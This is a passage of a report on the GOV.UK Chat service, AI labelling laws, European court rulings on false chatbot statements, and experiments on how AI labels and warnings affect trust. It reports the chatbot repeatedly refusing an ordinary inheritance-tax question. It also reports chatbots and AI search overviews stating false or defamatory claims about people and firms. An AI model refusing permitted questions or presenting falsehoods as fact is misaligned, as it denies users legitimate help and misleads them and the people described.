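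The tax lawyer Dan Neidle made similar criticisms in *The Times*. Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, reports that his examples included tax-free childcare and capital gains tax. *The model is not the service* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory, describes the childcare exchange. The user asked what would happen if an income of £99,000 rose by £1,000, and the chatbot reportedly answered that the person would still be eligible because no upper income limit applied at that level.

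The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which GDS belongs to, rejected the criticism and said that the chatbot had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. The department has a point about the chatbot's conclusion on childcare, because parents lose eligibility when their expected adjusted net income is over £100,000, and a rise from £99,000 takes this person exactly to the limit. But the chatbot did not mention the limit, so the user would not know that one more pound would end their eligibility. It also did not ask whether £99,000 was their salary or their adjusted net income, which can include other earnings.

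The chatbot can also be too cautious. When Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, the chatbot repeatedly refused to answer. On the third attempt, it returned a message that the answer did not meet its content guidelines, and rewording the question did not help. If GDS classes such questions as requests for advice, they are out of scope and these refusals don't lower the 88% answer rate.

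Users bear most of the consequences of a wrong answer. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat: terms and conditions* (2025) makes them responsible for checking accuracy. Which? explains that someone who acts on a wrong answer still owes the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its own incorrect advice only if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be extremely unfair. Which? thinks this defence is unlikely to succeed because the app repeatedly displays reminders to check its answers. The launch press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), nevertheless promised "clear, reliable answers instantly".

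### What users believed about errors

In the 2023 trial, some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. Later research, which GDS describes in *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), identified three mistaken beliefs. Some people thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question incorrectly. Some thought an answer could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Others thought they could spot any errors.

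The first belief is partly true, since most of the hallucinations in 2023 followed ambiguous or inappropriate questions, but the question about giving a house to a sister was clear. People who hold the second belief confuse the guidance with a model's summary of it. Someone who asked about the capital gains rule probably didn't already know it, and so would have been unlikely to spot an error in the answer.

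Users also took the GOV.UK crown logo as a sign that the chatbot was trustworthy. GDS therefore tried to make the web version look related to GOV.UK but visibly different, with an avatar, an emoji in the welcome message and the word "experimental". It avoided images of robots and magic because they can obscure how the technology works.

GDS needed several attempts to write an effective warning about errors. It first put a short notice on the start page and then tried a separate "before you start" page, but neither worked well enough. It then moved the warning into the chat, as a series of messages timed so users could read each one before the next appeared. The messages explained what hallucination is and warned that the chatbot could present incorrect information confidently. Users had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". GDS described errors as a limitation of all generative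 AI so users would not think the problem was specific to this chatbot.

After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. GDS reports that this was much higher than before, but some of the increase may come from wording, because earlier tests asked the question slightly differently. The figure also doesn't measure whether participants checked the chatbot's answers.

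Each answer links to its sources so that users can check it more easily. GDS originally listed the sources for its own team, then noticed that users followed them when they wanted more detail or reassurance. The links are more useful for checking what an answer states than for finding what it omits, because the pensioner with other income would have to read the guidance closely enough to notice that total income counts.

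Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council commented under GDS's article that most of the effort seemed to go into explaining why the product was not good enough, and asked why GDS did not wait until hallucinations had been solved. Kuba Bartwicki, the lead designer, replied that accuracy had improved consistently since 2023 and that testing in the open would help GDS find the remaining faults.

GDS shortened the warnings for the app. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three opening screens, one each on what the chatbot is for, the need to check its answers, and how GDS uses conversation data. In the chat itself, one message replaced the web version's three introductory messages. The 80% figure comes from the longer web version, so understanding may be lower in the app. Users also told GDS that the chatbot felt more capable than they expected from the government, which could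 make them less likely to open the links.

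## What does a machine-generated label say, and who requires one?

Users of GOV.UK Chat are told that they are using an AI system, that its answers can be wrong, and which pages an answer came from. Labelling laws mostly require notices about whether a machine was involved, which do not help a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### What a reader can infer

| Message | What it tells the reader about a particular answer |
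|---|---|
| "You are talking to a machine" | No person is replying, but the answer could be right or wrong |
| "A machine wrote this text" | How the text came about, but not whether it is true |
| "This answer may be wrong", on every answer | The system makes mistakes, but this answer is no more suspect than the next |
| "This answer may be wrong", only where software has found a problem | This answer is more likely to be wrong than one without the warning, if the software works |
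| "This answer comes from these documents" | Where to check it, and perhaps how old the information is |
| An invisible mark | Nothing, unless the reader has software that detects it |

A notice helps a reader judge a particular answer only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, or the other way round. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an answer with a notice is wrong:

P(wrong | notice) = P(notice | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(notice)

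Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong. If every answer has the notice, an answer with the notice has a 10% chance of being wrong, the same as any answer from the system. Now suppose software adds the notice to only 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. Of the 150 answers with the notice, 60 are wrong, or 40%. Of the 850 without it, 40 are wrong, or about 5%.

A label on every answer can still correct a false belief about who wrote the text. Someone who thought a lawyer had written a memo might reasonably change their opinion of it after learning that a machine had. But they need not think less of it. In Vals AI's July 2025 test of legal research, the AI products scored about ten points higher than the human lawyers.

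Links give readers more information only if they open the linked page, where an old date may show that the content is no longer current.

Invisible marks are meant to be read by software. One kind is metadata, which is stored in the file alongside the text and usually disappears when someone copies the words into an email. Another is a statistical watermark. As the model writes, software makes it favour tokens from a secret list that keeps changing, and a detector with access to the list counts how many appear. If the list always contains half the possible tokens, ordinary text of 200 tokens should include about 100 from it, with a standard deviation of 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. In a ten-token answer, the same 70% share would be only 1.3 standard deviations above average, so a reply such as "£12.71 an hour"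 is too short to carry a reliable watermark.

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets three duties that affect text. They apply to providers, who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and to deployers, who use one in their work.

Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The marking requirement covers a chatbot's answers, but it does not require a visible label. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied.

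The third duty requires deployers to disclose that text is AI-generated, but only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. A private answer to one user probably falls outside this rule. Deployers are also exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Suppose a newspaper uses a chatbot to draft an article on the minimum wage. The chatbot's provider has to mark the draft invisibly. If the newspaper publishes the draft unchecked, the article must carry a visible label, even if every figure is right. If an editor reviews the draft and the newspaper takes responsibility for it, no visible label is necessary, even if the editor missed an outdated rate of £12.21.

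The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July. The Omnibus postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the duties in Article 50 still applied from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. However, Tech Jack Solutions, citing an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says providers of systems already in use before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the invisible marks. That date has now passed, so older chatbots are no longer exempt.

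Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Companies don't have to label content they published before the rules applied.

The European Commission has published guidelines, and a code of practice covers marking and labelling. Cobalt notes that the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign it must still comply with Article 50. The code's first draft, from December 2025, called for providers to combine several marking techniques because none was sufficient alone.

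### China

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further than Article 50 by requiring visible labels on ordinary chatbot text. The company that runs the service can put a notice at the beginning, middle or end of the text, or display one prominently in the chat window. It must also add metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the company's name or code.

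People who post AI-generated text online have to declare it, and the platforms they use have to check. If a platform finds metadata identifying the text as AI-generated, it labels the post as AI-generated. If it finds no such metadata but the user has declared the content, it labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If it finds neither but detects signs of AI, it labels the post as suspected of being AI-generated. The labels reflect how certain the platform is about the text's origin, so a true post can get the same label as a false one.

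The measures have no general exception for text that a person has reviewed. A user can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider must first make clear that the user is now responsible for labelling it, and must keep records for at least six months.

### American states

The main state laws cover narrower situations, usually to stop people from mistaking software for a human.

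| Law | Does it cover a chatbot's text answers? | Who must give the notice? | Exception for human-reviewed text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, patient communications (AB 3030, 2025) | Yes, if they contain a patient's clinical information | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices | Yes, if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the text |
| California, bots (SB 1001, 2019) | Only if someone uses a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | The person using the bot | No |
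| California, companion chatbots (SB 243, 2026) | Yes, if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human | The operator | No |
| California, AI transparency (SB 942, 2026) | No, only images, video and audio | Providers of large generative AI systems | Does not apply |
| Utah, consumer AI (2024, amended 2025) | Yes, if the consumer clearly asks whether they are talking to AI; some licensed professions must disclose it unprompted in high-risk conversations | The business or professional | No separate exception, but the law concerns systems with little or no human oversight |
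| Maine, chatbots in commerce (2025) | Yes, if a reasonable consumer could mistake the chatbot for a human | The business | No |

The law on patient communications is the most useful to someone who doubts an answer, because the notice must also explain how to contact a human. Its exception for reviewed messages is reasonable if the reviewer checks the facts. But if a doctor skims a message and misses an error, the patient receives the wrong answer without a label.

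### Does a warning protect the company?

Complying with a labelling law does not settle who is responsible for a false answer. In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich considered an answer that already had a machine-generated label and links. The case arose from a search for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The search produced a text headed "Übersicht mit KI" ("overview with AI"), which began with "Yes" and connected two related publishing companies to subscription traps and to businesses they had nothing to do with. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that mentioned neither publisher.

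The court treated the overview as Google's own statement. Google's AI had worded and structured the overview itself and added claims that were not on any of the linked pages. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a company remains liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline that people understand without reading the article, and said the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

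The judges also noted that the overview contained no notice that it might be unreliable. The case therefore did not test whether a prominent error warning would have been enough, although the comparison with headlines suggests it might not have been.

Basing the text on real sources would not necessarily have protected Google either. Some claims, such as one that the publishers ignored written enquiries, might have come from customer reviews. The court banned these too, because Google had adopted them as its own and could not show they were true.

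The ruling is a preliminary injunction, so it awarded no damages, but each further violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The court considered whether a company should have to check an answer only after a complaint. It did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google has announced an appeal.

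A court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning in September 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode attributed another former professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor complained on the day he learned of it, and Google declined to act. The court observed that Google would have discovered the statements were false if it had put his objections to its own AI.

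Berlin judges reached a different result on 1 June 2026, in a trademark case about overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), they found that Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising. The text largely matched the ordinary search results, and every statement had a link. Staying close to the sources may therefore help a company more than a label, but the comparison is limited because the Munich case involved a different legal question.

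The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that everybody knows chatbots make mistakes. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed any specialist training. The clinic said the chatbot drew only on the clinic's web pages and frequently asked questions, which did not contain the false claim. If so, the error occurred despite retrieval grounding, which is supposed to prevent such errors.

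The court held on 12 May 2026 that many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It cited no study for this, though researchers have tested how labels affect belief. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust. After the complaint, the clinic had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist", and the judges took this as evidence that it could have done so before launch. They left open whether a company is liable when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

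DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm ruling as consistent with a 2024 Canadian decision. In that case, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that stated the opposite, but the tribunal held that he did not have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

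In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned users about errors. ChatGPT had falsely described the claimant, radio host Mark Walters, as accused of embezzlement, but the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage. The Munich publishers, by contrast, did not have to prove fault to get their injunction.

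A warning can also weaken the position of the person who relied on the answer, as Which? fears for taxpayers who use GOV.UK Chat.

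## Does a machine-generated label change what people believe?

In most experiments, a machine-generated label either makes people rate a text as slightly less accurate or has no measurable effect. When it lowers belief, it usually does so for true and false text alike, and it rarely changes people's opinions on the subject. In one experiment, the label made false posts more believable. Nearly all of this research used text whose author was in doubt, whereas someone using a chatbot already knows a machine is replying.

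### True and false headlines

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 1,976 Americans saw 16 news headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Eight were true headlines from mainstream news outlets, and eight were false ones from fact-checking websites. For each story, some participants saw the original headline and others saw one that ChatGPT had written from the article. Half the participants rated the headlines' accuracy from 1 ("certainly false") to 6 ("certainly true"), and the other half rated how likely they would be to share them.

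Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. Adding the words "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" to ChatGPT's headlines lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, so the label made readers a little more sceptical but no better at telling which headlines were false.

The researchers also put the label on some human-written headlines. Combined ratings for accuracy and sharing fell by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison, so the label caused the drop rather than anything in the text. When nothing was labelled, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, an advantage that the label roughly cancelled.

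Another group saw the false headlines labeled "False", which lowered ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much as the machine-generated label did. Participants evidently did not take "generated by AI" to mean "untrue". The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, found a smaller drop in perceived accuracy, 0.12 points.

### Accuracy ratings and opinions

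Most of these experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, who may respond differently from the general public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* avoided this by using a panel recruited from randomly chosen British addresses. In mid-2024, 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) on a page that looked like BBC News. For about half of them, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small "AI" icon.

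The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for basic income or on general concern about misinformation. The researchers suggest that support for a policy depends on long-held political views, which a single label is unlikely to change. However, everyone in the experiment read an article, so the results can't show whether the article persuaded anyone in the first place.

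*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* measured persuasion by asking 1,601 Americans for their views before and after they read a message. The messages covered four policies on which few people have firm opinions, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. A language model wrote them, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Some participants were told that "an expert AI model" had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

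The messages shifted support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the machine label and no label was 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so the label could plausibly have reduced persuasion by at most 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total shift. Judgments of the message's accuracy did not differ significantly either. Older participants, however, reacted about 3 points less favourably to the machine label than to the human one.

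Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief does not explain the lack of an effect. But the word "expert" may have offset some distrust of machines, and a plain "AI-generated" label could have had a different effect. The experiment also provides little evidence about how a label affects belief in false claims, because the messages contained no known errors.

Other research finds that a label can make a text seem less persuasive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review of research on health misinformation, reports that Ji and Zhang found this for texts that debunk false claims, whether a machine or a person had written them. But people's ratings of a political message do not reliably predict whether it changes their minds, so this finding and the earlier one can both be right.

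### Answers to health questions

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information*, used material closer to a chatbot's answers. Participants read questions such as "What are the symptoms of burns?", each with a short answer written by either health professionals or GPT-4. A label above each answer attributed it to "Human Professionals" or "Artificial Intelligence", regardless of who had written it. Participants then rated their trust on a 13-question, five-point scale.

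| Who wrote the answer | Who the label named | Average trust, online survey (142 people) | Average trust, laboratory (40 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | Professionals | 4.01 | 3.67 |
| Professionals | AI | 3.76 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4 | Professionals | 4.07 | 3.92 |
| GPT-4 | AI | 3.87 | 3.78 |

In both studies, people trusted GPT-4's answers most when they were labelled as written by professionals, and professionals' answers least when they were labelled as written by AI. Averaged over the labels, trust in GPT-4's answers was higher than trust in professionals' answers by 0.08 points in the survey and 0.23 in the laboratory. Averaged over the actual authors, the AI label lowered trust by 0.22 and 0.13 points, compared with the professional label. Participants' comments help explain these opposite effects. Many found AI answers simpler and better structured, but some said they trusted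 professionals more because of their training and their duty not to misinform patients.

Every answer had a label, so the studies cannot show whether the AI label lowered trust or the professional label raised it. This gap matters to a company deciding whether to label answers that currently have no label. About nine in ten participants were under 35. Two researchers had checked GPT-4's answers against those of the professionals, so the results do not show how a label affects trust in a hallucination.

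The laboratory study tracked eye movements to see whether the label made people read more carefully. In some comparisons, participants looked at the text more often when it was labeled as AI-generated. But the main analysis found no significant effect of the label on how they looked at the text, so the more frequent looks are weak evidence of closer reading.

### Experiments that found no effect

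In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 participants rated human-written news reports, health articles, travel descriptions or jokes. The researchers credited each text at random to a person, a person with AI assistance or an AI. The stated source made no difference to how trustworthy, original or well presented participants found the text, but they were less satisfied with it and considered its creator less qualified when they thought AI was involved.

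*Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (2026) compared 383 people who saw an AI label with 391 who saw no source. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of five ratings. Average trustworthiness was 5.21 with the label and 5.38 without it, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. An experiment of this size would detect a true effect that small only about half the time, so the result is compatible with the small drops in the Zurich and British experiments.

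*Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* (2025) reports that labels had no significant effect on any of the five ratings young people gave anti-vaping advertisements. A quarter of the participants failed a check on the labelling, but the results were similar when they were excluded.

*When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026) reviewed 47 journalism studies, 28 of which reported how attributing news to AI affected its credibility. Most of the 28 found no effect or one that depended on the circumstances, while fewer found a positive or negative effect. The reviewers conclude that attributing news to AI does not uniformly reduce its credibility. However, a count like this can understate a small effect, because a small study that misses the effect counts as much as a large one that detects it.

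The effect of a label also depends on what it is compared with. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) labelled news as the work of either AI or a human journalist and asked 207 people to assess it. Participants considered AI a less credible source for both political and non-political news, but were less willing to share AI-labelled news only when it was political. As in the health studies, some of the difference in credibility may come from the reassurance of a human byline. An AI label added to news with no byline might have a smaller effect.

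### When a label made false posts more believable

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that a label raised belief in false science posts and lowered belief in correct ones, the opposite of what they had predicted.

The study used articles from a Chinese website that debunks scientific rumours. ChatGPT rewrote them as posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. Four of the final posts gave the correct science and four repeated the rumours. They covered cancer risks from food, washing food, heart health and eye disease. In spring 2024, 433 people recruited through a Chinese survey platform read all eight posts and rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5. Software chose at random which posts had a red notice at the top: "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

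The label lowered the average rating of correct posts by 0.21 points. Its effect on false posts follows from the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model. Taking a labelled correct post as the reference, with a score of zero, the averages were:

| | Without label | With label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct posts | +0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| False posts | −0.63 | +0.09 | +0.71 |

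Without labels, participants rated correct posts 0.84 points more credible than false ones. The label removed this difference, with false posts rated slightly higher, though not significantly. (The effects come from unrounded figures.)

A strength of the design is that each person rated several posts, so the analysis could account for some people being more trusting than others. The gap between the label's effects on correct and false posts was 0.92 points (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.05), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result also held when the researchers allowed for differences between posts and for participants' prior knowledge.

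The effect is much less certain for other texts. The study used only four false posts, which the researchers had selected for being unconvincing. In a pretest with 50 people, each had to score between 1.5 and 2.5 out of 5. Such posts have more room to gain credibility than to lose it, whereas a typical hallucination is plausible from the start. The effect also varied by subject. Among people with average attitudes to AI, the label added 1.05 points for false posts about food. The overall increase was 0.71, so the increase for posts about disease must have been much smaller, perhaps around 0.4.

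The label's wording may have mattered too. Participants knew in advance that some posts were incorrect, so they had reason to look for clues, and some might have taken "detected" to mean that somebody had checked the post. The experiment tested only one label, so it cannot rule this out. Lin and Zhang do not mention preregistering their analysis, and they measured credibility with a single question per post.

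The next table compares the experiments by expressing each change as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible rating.

| Experiment | Text | Compared with | Change in perceived accuracy, credibility or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | True and false headlines | No label | −4% |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment | True and false headlines | No label | −2% |
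| *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* | Policy article | No label | −4% |
| Sun and colleagues, survey | Health answers | Human label | −6% |
| Sun and colleagues, laboratory | Health answers | Human label | −3% |
| Lin and Zhang | Correct science posts | No label | −5% |
| Lin and Zhang | False science posts | No label | +18% |

The drop for correct posts is consistent with the other results, but the increase for false posts is at least three times as large as any other change in the table and goes in the opposite direction. It is also larger than the 12% drop in perceived accuracy that the word "False" caused in Zurich on the same measure. Altay and Gilardi, who also varied whether the text was true but used more people and more items, found that the label made false headlines less believable.

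Lin and Zhang know of no earlier study with the same pattern. They suggest that Chinese readers' more favourable view of AI could explain the difference from Western results, but they did not test this by comparing countries. The subjects, the label and the format also differed. The experiment is good evidence that a label can backfire under some conditions, but it doesn't reliably show how often that would happen. Someone needs to repeat it with many more false texts, including convincing ones, and with several versions of the label.

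### Why a label might affect belief

One explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs better. It predicts that a label will lower belief in any text, as it did in Zurich, and will lower it more among people who dislike AI. Lin and Zhang found that the label lowered the credibility of correct posts about food by 0.19 points among people with relatively favourable attitudes to AI and by 0.44 among those with relatively negative ones. But the label raised the credibility of false posts about food by 0.69 points even among people with negative attitudes, which aversion cannot explain.

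The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls the opposite tendency the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines are objective and accurate. The court in Hamm made a similar assumption about consumers. Morosoli and colleagues cite an experiment that gives this assumption some support, in which people found news more credible when its label attributed it to a machine. But most of the experiments in the table suggest slight distrust.

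Lin and Zhang use both tendencies to explain their result. They suggest that the false posts looked like plain facts, which people expect a machine to get right, while the correct posts offered explanations, which people prefer to get from a human with expertise and warmth. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the data and did not measure what participants thought machines were good at.

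Readers may take the label to mean that no human was involved. This explanation has the best support because Altay and Gilardi tested it by changing what people thought the label meant. In their second experiment, they gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated" before showing them any headlines. They told one group that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its style, another that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and a third that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article.

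The label had no significant effect on ratings with either of the first two definitions. When it was defined as meaning that AI had done everything, it lowered ratings by 0.08 points, close to the 0.10-point drop when participants were given no definition. People who see an unexplained label therefore seem to assume full automation. A newspaper that uses AI only to polish its articles could avoid most of the drop in ratings by explaining this.

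Unfamiliarity with generative AI may also contribute to the penalty. In the British experiment, half the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in journalism. The researchers expected the explanation to make the label more damaging, but it reduced the damage. Their estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and about 0.08 among those who had. More than half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If unfamiliarity caused much of the penalty in 2024, the penalty may be smaller now that far more people use chatbots.

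### What happens to text without a label

When only some machine-written items have a label, readers may assume that unlabeled items are reliable or written by people. Researchers first studied this problem in fact-checking, where warnings on some false stories can make false stories without a warning more believable. They call this the implied truth effect.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), looked for the same effect with AI labels on images. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with authentic photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images were labeled, as "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants judged whether the events in the pictures had really happened.

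Both labels reduced belief in the images that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations, while belief in the unlabelled images rose by about 0.05. If a platform labelled only one fake in ten and this increase stayed the same, belief in the nine unlabelled fakes would rise by more in total than belief in the labelled one fell. The increase would probably be smaller if people rarely saw a label, so this is an upper estimate.

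Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover with headlines in either experiment, even though in the second they told participants that any AI-generated headlines would be labelled, which gave people a good reason to trust the unlabelled ones more. The German result may differ because it involved pictures, which can look like direct proof that something happened, while a headline is only a claim. Seeing labelled headlines also did not significantly change people's trust in the news.

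If a chatbot puts an error warning on only some of its answers, users might assume that it has checked the rest and trust those answers more. This spillover isn't a concern when the chatbot labels every answer, because none are left unlabelled.

### How far the results apply to chatbots

In these experiments, the label gave readers new information about the author. When the persuasion study named no author, 39% of participants thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. With the machine label, about 95% thought AI had written it. Someone who has just typed a question into ChatGPT already knows that AI will write the answer, so a label should barely change their belief about the author. If the label works by changing that belief, it should have almost no effect in a chatbot.

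Chatbot users know that a machine will answer, and this may have made them more or less trusting before they typed the question. A label on the answer comes too late to change that. The remedy that worked for headlines was to correct readers' often mistaken assumption that no human took part in writing the article. That remedy isn't available for chatbot answers, because the assumption is usually right.

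Direct evidence from conversations is limited. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* compares written messages, but its published version cites work by Boissin and colleagues (2025) in which people discussed conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations reduced belief in the theories, and the effect did not differ significantly with who people had been led to believe was replying. This suggests that who people think they are talking to matters little even in a chat. But the model was arguing against false beliefs, so the result does not show whether a label would protect users when the model is wrong.

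Lin and Zhang also cite a study of online-shopping chatbots by Cheng, Bao and colleagues (2022) as evidence that disclosure can make information more credible if people find the AI approachable. Customers using a shopping assistant may not know whether they are dealing with a person, so the disclosure could still give them new information.

The results on headlines and articles apply more directly when people read an answer outside the chat, for example when an employee pastes it into a memo and colleagues don't know a machine wrote it. They may also apply more directly to summaries on search pages, which people can mistake for quotations from a website. Going by most of the experiments, though, a label in either place would make readers about as sceptical of right answers as of wrong ones.

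To measure the effect in a chatbot, researchers would have to give users the same mix of true and plausible false answers, tell everyone that a machine is replying, and vary only whether each answer has a label. None of the experiments described here did this. Such a label may have little effect, since the GOV.UK Chat users who thought official guidance ruled out errors could have believed this even while knowing that a machine had written the answer.

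## Do labels, warnings and citations help people rely on the right answers?

A label that makes people trust a chatbot less may not help them, because they may reject right answers along with wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a reader accepts 80% of each kind. If a label cuts acceptance to 70% of each kind, the reader accepts one fewer wrong answer but also nine fewer right ones.

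This could be worthwhile if the harm from accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times the benefit from accepting a right one, as it might be for a drug dose. It also depends on whether readers who reject a right answer look it up elsewhere, which only takes time, or give up and go without it. For most everyday questions, though, a label is useful only if it reduces acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones.

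### How experiments measure reliance

Appropriate reliance, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, is hard to observe in people who would have given the same answer without the chatbot. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, therefore had people answer each question twice, first alone and then after reading advice from GPT-4o. They counted only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice, so that people had to choose between the two. Their main measure is a ratio:

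appropriate reliance ratio = share who switch to good advice / share who switch to bad advice

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. In the 100-answer example, the ratio is 1 both without the label (80/80) and with it (70/70). With the label, the reader relied on the chatbot less but was no better at choosing which answers to rely on.

Other experiments record how often people's final answers agree with right and wrong advice, or how often people open the sources. These measures can give different results. Analysis Group (2026), an economic consultancy, describes a literature review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey that separates scepticism, verification and reliance, which researchers often conflate. A person can suspect that an answer is wrong but use it without checking.

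### A warning on every answer

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 Americans online. Each person answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Half of the advice they received on the LSAT questions was wrong.

One group received plain advice. A second group received the same kind of advice, but it always ended with a warning that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw red or pink highlighting on words for which the model's uncertainty was high. The last group received arguments for an answer but not the answer itself. The table gives the results for the LSAT questions.

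| Version of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Warning on every answer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Of the three altered versions, only the one with the warning raised the ratio significantly. This is surprising because the warning was identical on right and wrong advice, so it gave no clue about which was which. It may have prompted people to check the argument themselves, which they could do because an LSAT logic question includes all the necessary information. However, the warning changed the time people spent on the advice less than the other two alterations did, so there is little sign that they checked it more carefully.

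In the jar task, the warning did not significantly improve the ratio. People could not count the hidden beans, so even a cautious person had no good way to test the advice. This fits the idea that a general warning helps only people who can check the advice, but the evidence is weak. Bo and colleagues calculated the ratio once for the LSAT task and three times for the jar task, using different definitions of switching. They compared three altered versions with plain advice on each of these four ratios, and only one of the twelve comparisons was significant, which could easily happen by chance.

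The benefit also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Highlighting reduced switching to wrong advice by 18 percentage points and switching to right advice by 14, which looks like a small gain when half the advice is wrong. For a chatbot that is right 90 times in 100, the same rates would prevent about two switches to wrong answers and lose about 13 switches to right ones. (The drop for right advice was not statistically significant, so the true loss could be smaller.)

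Each participant saw the warning only four times. Bo and colleagues caution that regular users may learn to ignore a constant warning, a problem known as alarm fatigue. They suggest varying it or showing it only when errors are especially likely.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had relied on the advice correctly. Across all four LSAT groups, confidence rose more after people chose wrongly between their own answer and the advice than after they chose correctly.

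### Statements of confidence

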